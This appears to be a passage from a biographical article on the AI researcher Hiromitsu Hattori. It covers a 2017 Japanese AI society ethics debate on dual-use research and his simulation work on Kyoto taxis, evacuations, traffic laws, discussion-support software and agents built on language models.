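The debate took place in Nagoya on 24 May 2017, during the society's annual conference. About half the audience came from outside the society. Some had asked whether the committee had ever discussed military uses. Shiono, who thought there was almost no debate in Japan about autonomous weapons, asked Gal whether researchers should have to think about them. Gal, who had worked on such weapons during military service in Israel, called this a heavy burden for engineers but thought they should keep possible misuse in mind. Gal then asked the engineers whether they should build a technology just because they could.

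Satoshi Kurihara, who had edited the journal with Matsuo in 2014, answered that engineers could not say they would refrain from building what they were able to build, but had to do it properly. Hattori spoke next, for the only time in the recorded discussion. The report of the panel exists only in Japanese. In translation, Hattori's answer runs roughly as follows:

- Asked whether to do what is technically possible, Hattori could only answer that if it can be done, one does it (技術的にできるならやる).
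- People call technology neutral, or speak of dual use, meaning that it can serve both civilian and military purposes. It does have a negative side, but many engineers surely believe that their work makes society better.
- Hattori wanted to do what was technically possible and to think about how to use it better.

Takeda agreed that engineers build what they can, but called Kurihara's view "probably an excuse". He said engineers make things hoping to improve the world, but do not know whether they will. Takeda named only Kurihara, but the criticism applies at least as well to Hattori, who had just appealed to engineers' faith in their work. Takeda added that if the guidelines ever became a real constraint, researchers who create a new technology might have to identify and assess its effects on society, including harmful ones.

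Hori wanted to separate what individuals, the research community and the country should each decide. Hori would never do military research personally, but noted that any technology could have military uses, even a shogi program. The society could ask its members to use their imagination to foresee misuse and prevent it.

Hattori's answer is plausible as a prediction about the profession. Gal expected some countries to go on developing autonomous weapons despite a ban, and another panellist, Hiroshi Yamakawa, thought the profits from AI made it almost impossible to stop development. But what engineers in general will do does not determine what any one of them should do. Hori refuses military work knowing that others will accept it. The belief that engineers improve society is not much help either, since the editors of the 2014 cover also meant well.

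The speakers differ most over when to think about harm. Hattori mentioned finding better uses but not assessing the risks beforehand. A team might model how individual residents move around a city to plan evacuations, and the police could use that model to work out how to trap a crowd of protesters. A good evacuation plan would not remove that risk, but an assessment at the start might lead the team to release only combined results and keep the models of individuals private. Hattori could accept such an assessment and still build the simulation. The two would conflict if an assessment found no safe way to proceed. Hattori's rule, as stated, makes no exception for that case, and Takeda did not say that a bad result should stop the work.

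One weakness of Takeda's proposal is that researchers who assess their own inventions have an interest in finding them harmless. Hori's shogi example raises another difficulty. If everything has some military use, a list of possible misuses won't separate dangerous projects from ordinary ones, so someone must also judge how likely and serious each misuse is. Article 7 already has members examine the results of their work and strive to prevent misuse, but none of the nine articles specifies when they should not build something. Hattori's answer is therefore compatible with the guidelines. It was a short reply to a general question, and he said nothing about building weapons.

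### Other service, and the committee since 2018

Hattori also chaired SIG-DOCMAS, JSAI's special interest group on data-oriented mining and simulation. *2018年定時社員総会（第33回）* (2018), a report to the society's general meeting, lists Hattori as chair for the year from April 2017. The group held sessions at a workshop in Hokkaido and at a joint meeting of the society's groups near Tokyo, where it had nine presentations and about 80 participants. Its subject was much closer to Hattori's technical work than the ethics committee's was.

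JSAI posted a greeting from the ethics committee's new chair on 6 August 2018 and updated the list of members. The notice itself includes no names. One later member is probably Rafał Rzepka of Hokkaido University, who says in the undated profile *Rafał Rzepka* that he is on the society's "AI Ethics Board".

The committee has since taken up security and the autonomy of AI, which Matsuo named at the end of the 2017 debate, along with newer subjects. JSAI held a conference session on security technology in 2018 and another in 2019 on whether AI research is free. In 2019 the committee also created an award for work on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of AI. A session on creativity and copyright followed in 2022, and a message about large generative models came out in April 2023. On 29 May 2026, JSAI posted a report on the selection for the third ELSI award, and on 13 June it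 posted a proposal for its fortieth anniversary.

The sources found do not show whether Hattori stayed on the committee after August 2018 or took part in any of this later work. Hattori's researchmap profile mentions AIR in connection with ELSI, but does not mention the committee.

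## Simulation and discussion tools at Ritsumeikan, 2014 to 2026

At Ritsumeikan, Hattori's simulations shifted from reproducing how people drive towards testing policies and laws before they are adopted. In *Analysing and Modeling Individualities of Taxi Drivers' Driving Behaviors using Probe-Car Data* (2015), Kingetsu and Hattori presented traffic simulation as an effective way to evaluate public transport policy and regulation. On researchmap, Hattori lists designing institutions and social information systems as a recent goal. With colleagues from AIR, Hattori also built software that shows people in a discussion what other groups think.

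### Taxi drivers and their territories

Kingetsu and Hattori (2018) used vehicle tracking data in *Modeling Individual Strategies of Taxis Using Probe-Data*, because interviewing drivers one at a time, as in the Kyoto driving studies, would take too long for a whole city. A taxi company gave the researchers the logs of 799 taxis that worked mainly in Kyoto between 12 January and 18 February 2014. Each record holds the time, the taxi's position and whether it had a passenger. Several drivers share a taxi, but this company's shifts change at fixed hours, so the researchers split the logs by time of day and treated each part as one driver's work.

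Kingetsu and Hattori first looked at how taxi drivers find passengers. Some wait at a taxi rank or near a station, and others cruise the streets. They took the average speed in the six minutes before each pick-up and treated 10 km/h or less as a sign of waiting. A taxi in a traffic jam is also slow, so they accepted a spot as a waiting place only if it had at least 70 pick-ups within a square of about 30 metres. Most drivers found around a tenth of their passengers by waiting, but more than 100 drivers found a fifth or more that way.

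The researchers then grouped drivers by where they work. They used a clustering program to group the pick-up points into 14 areas and added a fifteenth for everywhere outside the city. They calculated each driver's share of pick-ups in every area, and a second program sorted drivers with similar shares into ten classes. The 112 drivers in class 1 worked mostly in the north of Kyoto, and the 84 in class 4 mostly in the south.

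When a simulated taxi drops off a passenger, it draws its next destination and its way of working at random from these probabilities:

Pr(next place, waiting or cruising | time of day, driver class, current place)

The probabilities come from frequencies in the logs. In an invented example, drivers of one class dropped off 100 passengers in a certain street between ten and eleven in the morning. They found their next passenger 30 times by waiting at Kyoto Station, 50 times by cruising a shopping street, and 20 times elsewhere. An agent of that class in that street at that hour then heads for the station with a probability of 30 per cent.

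In the model, a cruising agent drives straight to its chosen street and always finds a passenger there, instead of wandering as a real driver would. The model also leaves out phone and app bookings, because the data excluded them for privacy reasons.

The experiment covered a morning from eight to noon on Kyoto's road network, without traffic lights. It had 200,000 private cars, 667 buses and 7,990 taxis. Kingetsu and Hattori compared the ten classes with a uniform model, in which all taxis used the same probabilities. On a map of where empty taxis spent their time, the two versions looked alike. The difference appeared when the researchers looked at one class at a time. The table gives the share of a class's pick-ups that fell in two of the areas:

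| Drivers and area | Tracking data | Ten classes | Uniform model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 in area 3 | 26% | 22% | 13% |
| Class 4 in area 3 | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| Class 1 in area 4 | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Class 4 in area 4 | 20% | 16% | 9% |

The ten-class model matches the data more closely in every row, without needing more computation. But its probabilities came from the same logs, so the match shows mainly that the drivers' habits persist in a crowded simulation. A harder test would be to build the classes from the January logs and use them to predict the February ones. Kingetsu and Hattori did not attempt a strict comparison with real traffic because the simulation lacked lorries and tourist coaches. They also noticed that the simulated taxis spent too little time on main roads, and attributed this to the simple route-finding method.

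The extra detail matters only for some policies. The uniform model did about as well for the overall spread of taxis across Kyoto, but only the ten-class model could show which drivers would lose work if the city closed a taxi rank in the south.

### Running every case

A single run of such a model gives one outcome for one set of conditions. Itsuki Noda's website lists Hattori as a member of a JST project, *Framework for Administration of Social Simulations on Massively Parallel Computers*, that aimed to run large simulations under as many conditions as the computers allow. Ritsumeikan University lists a January 2018 roadmap for this kind of research among Hattori's papers. The roadmap has six authors, with Noda first and Hattori last.

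The six start from the premise that it is difficult to experiment on a society. Individual behaviour is partly random, and interactions between people can amplify a small difference until it changes the outcome for a whole city. A planner therefore learns more from many simulation runs than from one. For evacuations, the group thinks it is nearly hopeless to search for an optimal plan, because nobody knows the details of a disaster in advance. It recommends looking for plans that work in most situations.

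Their example is a tsunami in the Tokai region. They combined 2,187 ways of assigning evacuees to destinations with eight population sizes, from 70 people to 10,000. The roughly 17,500 runs took about 30 days as a single process on an ordinary server chip, or two and a half minutes each. The plans ranked differently for evacuations of fewer than 3,000 people than for larger ones, so a town should have at least two plans. For an area of Kanazawa that gets heavy snow, there are 2²² possible scenarios, about 4.2 million, which would take some 20 years to run at the same pace. For Kitasenju, a crowded district of Tokyo surrounded by rivers, planners can adopt or leave out each of 44 measures, which gives 2⁴⁴ scenarios, about 18 trillion.

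Faster computers and better sampling of the scenarios can reduce these times, but they do not supply a theory of human behaviour. The six researchers acknowledge that social science has no definitive one. They also point out that people, unlike physical objects, may change what they do when they hear a simulation's result. For example, if a city announces that one evacuation route will be the fastest, too many people may take it.

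### Testing laws on simulated drivers

From 2019 to 2021 Hattori led a project to found a new field, the study of lawmaking by multi-agent simulation. In the final report, *Legislation based on Multi-Agent Simulation for Re-Design of AI Society* (Hattori, 2022), he wrote that legislators had relied on experts to foresee the effects of a law, but AI was changing society in unprecedented ways, and he thought people could no longer do this unaided. Legal experts would draft sets of laws, and simulations would test them to find the conditions under which they break down.

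KAKEN lists a budget of 6.5 million yen and Fumio Shimpo of Keio University as co-investigator. Hattori and Shimpo planned to build agents with different attitudes to the law, create a way to weigh a new law's benefits against its costs, and run many simulations at once to find the best set of laws. They would then apply the method to laws for controlling autonomous AI systems.

The method joins two programs, MACiMA and PROLEG. MACiMA is Hattori's city simulator, built on the GAMA simulation software. Its name stands for Multi-Agent City Simulation on GAMA, according to KAKEN's report for the 2019 fiscal year. PROLEG is a legal reasoning system that represents laws as logical statements. In MACiMA, both roads and cars are agents. A road agent sends each car the speed limit, and the car passes the limit and its own speed to PROLEG. If the car is too fast, PROLEG returns an instruction to slow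 down. Otherwise the car may keep its speed or accelerate. A researcher can try a different law by changing the statements in PROLEG, with almost no change to the simulator.

Hattori first tested speed limits. According to KAKEN's 2020 progress report, the legal reasoning affected traffic flow in a simulation of Kusatsu, a city in Shiga Prefecture. Hattori then rebuilt the connection between the programs so that thousands or tens of thousands of agents could use PROLEG in one simulation.

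In a second test, PROLEG applied a law that barred cars from entering a stretch of road while traffic there was above a set level. According to KAKEN's report for the 2021 fiscal year, the ban applied to particular classes of vehicle. Under the law, cars spread into the surrounding streets instead of crowding onto the main roads. Hattori found that the diverted cars had a shorter average journey time, so the law did not necessarily harm the drivers it restricted.

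This result is useful, but travel time is a narrow measure of a law. The cars that left the main road drove past people's homes, and the reported result did not account for the residents. A resident worried about noise or a child's walk to school might reject a rule that every driver likes.

The project also fell short of its plan. In the 2020 report Hattori wrote that testing a law requires agents that may break it and penalties that deter them. In an invented example, a driver values the time saved by ignoring a no-entry sign at 300 yen, and the fine is 7,000 yen. If the police catch one offender in 100, the expected fine is 70 yen and the driver ignores the sign. If they catch one in 20, the expected fine rises to 350 yen and the driver obeys. A simulation in which everyone obeys would give the same result for both levels of policing.

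Hattori was working on such agents in 2020, but the final report does not describe any. It also contains no results on weighing costs and benefits, finding the best laws or regulating AI. It lists two conference talks, both with titles about generating traffic flows, and no journal articles. The pandemic was partly responsible, because it restricted access to the laboratory's computers and ordinary laptops had too little memory for the simulations. Hattori did produce a platform on which others could test traffic laws cheaply.

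Hattori's group also used simulation to study how people choose to travel. Ritsumeikan University lists a September 2021 talk on how changes in travel behaviour affect carbon dioxide emissions, and a March 2022 talk on MACiMA agents that choose their means of transport. A simulation can only estimate how much a new bus line would reduce emissions if its agents can switch from driving to taking the bus. The list gives no results for either talk.

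Two other traffic papers in the KAKENHI database, on motorway merging and lane management, are by Tomoya Hattori (服部友哉), not Hiromitsu Hattori. NII, the institute that runs the database, includes them in its record because Hiromitsu Hattori took part in the project that produced them.

### Showing one group what another thinks

The discussion software continued AIR's work on conflicts of values. Mamoru Yoshizoe, Hattori and colleagues including Ema, Osawa and Kanzaki introduced a prototype called AIR-VAS in *Values Awareness Support* (2018). They suspected that people who learn another community's opinions become more aware of different values and think of new ideas. Yoshizoe has been first author of most papers on the system.

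The prototype showed how often people used each word and drew a network of words that appeared together. If a group discussing care robots often used "robot" and "lonely" in the same remark, a line would join the two words. A group that saw "robot" joined to "cost" in another group's network might realise that it had not discussed money. The team used the prototype in a workshop and compared the display with the discussion, but the abstract gives no measure of how much the prototype helped.

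By 2021 AIR-VAS could pick out an opinion characteristic of one group and add it to the other groups' networks while they were still talking. Yoshizoe and colleagues (2021) tested which kinds of displayed information made people notice something new. That December, Ito, Yoshizoe and Hattori tried to present the opinions in more natural sentences in *Development of an Information Presentation Mechanism Based on Clause Structure* (2021).

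The choice of opinions was a more serious problem. In *Information Sharing Method Between Groups Using Distributed Representation for Discussion Support System*, Yoshizoe and Hattori (2022) found that choosing them by word counts did not always produce good material for discussion. "Grandmother would feel lonely" and "old people need company" have no words in common, so a system that counts words could offer the second remark as a new idea to a group that had just made the first. The new version uses a language model to turn each remark into a list of numbers, so that remarks with similar meanings have similar lists. It can then look for a group whose discussion differs in meaning.

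In the Japanese abstract of the same paper, Yoshizoe and Hattori report that they analysed real discussions and confirmed that the method could supply qualitatively different information from other groups. This tests the selection of remarks, but not whether participants came to understand one another's values, which would require questioning them before and after the discussion. A later version also divides a discussion into scenes, and in an experiment the unusual ideas it selected led participants to more varied ideas of their own. This result is closer to the original aim, although people can produce new ideas without understanding why others hold different views.

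Hattori also co-wrote a 2021 journal article on the moral content of viewers' comments about news programmes on ABEMA, a Japanese streaming service. The researchers assumed that viewers comment from their own sense of right and wrong. Such comments are easy to collect, but they record only the values of viewers who feel strongly enough to write.

For the newest experiment, in February 2026, Arisa Naka of Ritsumeikan put out a call for about 15 people to join three 20-minute discussions using AIR-VAS. Participants would talk with one another and with an AI agent on a monitor. The earlier system relayed what real people in another group had said. If the agent makes up its own opinions, participants may still get new ideas, but they would no longer learn what people in another group believe.

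### Agents that run on language models

Hattori adopted language models for simulation because detailed agents take a lot of work to build. Hattori, Kato and Yoshizoe (2024) argue that abstract models without individual characteristics become less relevant to what the people concerned want to know, and make it hard to check a policy's effects thoroughly. Detailed models need new work for each simulation, and data on how people differ is often lacking. Hattori had met both problems before, when modelling drivers required long interviews and modelling taxis required five weeks of logs.

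*Constructing LLM-based Agent Model and its Application to Multi-Agent Simulation* (Kato, Hattori and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to build simulation agents with a large language model. Kato, Hattori and Yoshizoe followed it in 2025 with a journal article of nearly the same title. In the usual design, a program gives the model a written description of a person and a situation, and the model generates the person's next action. If the description is of a 70-year-old with a bad knee who has missed the bus in the rain, the output might be to take a taxi, even though no programmer wrote a rule about knees or rain.

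The 2024 conference paper is part of a project Hattori leads from 2023 to 2027 on using interactive simulation to design urban space around people. NII records two other talks from the project in 2024. One was about a simulation for analysing how people move around a city, and the other, with Naoki Sugie and Yoshizoe, was about a tool that lets people take part in planning policies. Hattori's keywords in the database now include tangible interfaces, which let people change a computer model by handling physical objects.

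The money comes from a fund for international research, and Hattori has recently written with Luis Alberto Alonso Pastor and Kent Larson of the City Science group at the MIT Media Lab. The aggregator rankdblp lists a 2026 paper by the three of them with Soma Endo and Yoshizoe at ICAART, a conference on agents and AI. It also lists a 2025 paper by Naka, Yoshizoe and Hattori at HAI, a conference on human-agent interaction. It gives neither paper's title.

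### Whether simulated citizens can replace real ones

Language models can easily populate a simulated city with plausible people, but those people may not make the choices real residents would. *What Limits LLM-based Human Simulation* (2025) attributes this problem to people's individual preferences, experiences and complicated behaviour. It proposes training models on broader and less biased behavioural data, and checking simulations systematically against real data. *Simulating Strategic Reasoning* (2025), which compares single language models with systems of several, gives a more optimistic assessment but suggests a modest use for them, in preliminary exploration of how people might behave.

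The older agents' choices are easier to trace. A researcher can see that a simulated driver released the accelerator because one rule ranked above another, or that a taxi went to the station because 30 drivers in 100 had done so. Nobody can trace a language model's choice in this way, and small changes in its instructions can change the answer. If a new bus line appears to persuade 12 per cent of agents to give up driving, but only 5 per cent after the prompt is reworded, the result depends on the wording as much as on the policy. Researchers can at least repeat each comparison with several wordings and distrust any ranking of policies that changes between them.

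Researchers could use the taxi study for a stronger test. They could give language-model agents a description of a class 1 driver, without the logs, and check whether about 26 per cent of the agents' pick-ups fall in area 3. If so, the language model has supplied knowledge that would otherwise have taken weeks of tracking to collect. If the agents all crowd into the centre, they are no better than the uniform model, however sensible their explanations sound. Even a pass would be evidence only about Kyoto taxis on ordinary days, while planners usually want to know about a change that has not happened yet.

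Even accurate agents would be a poor substitute for consultation. They can help planners discard a bus route that nobody would use, but they respond only to the options and measures that a designer has chosen. The no-entry rule looked good because Hattori measured journey times, whereas residents at a public meeting could have asked about the side streets.
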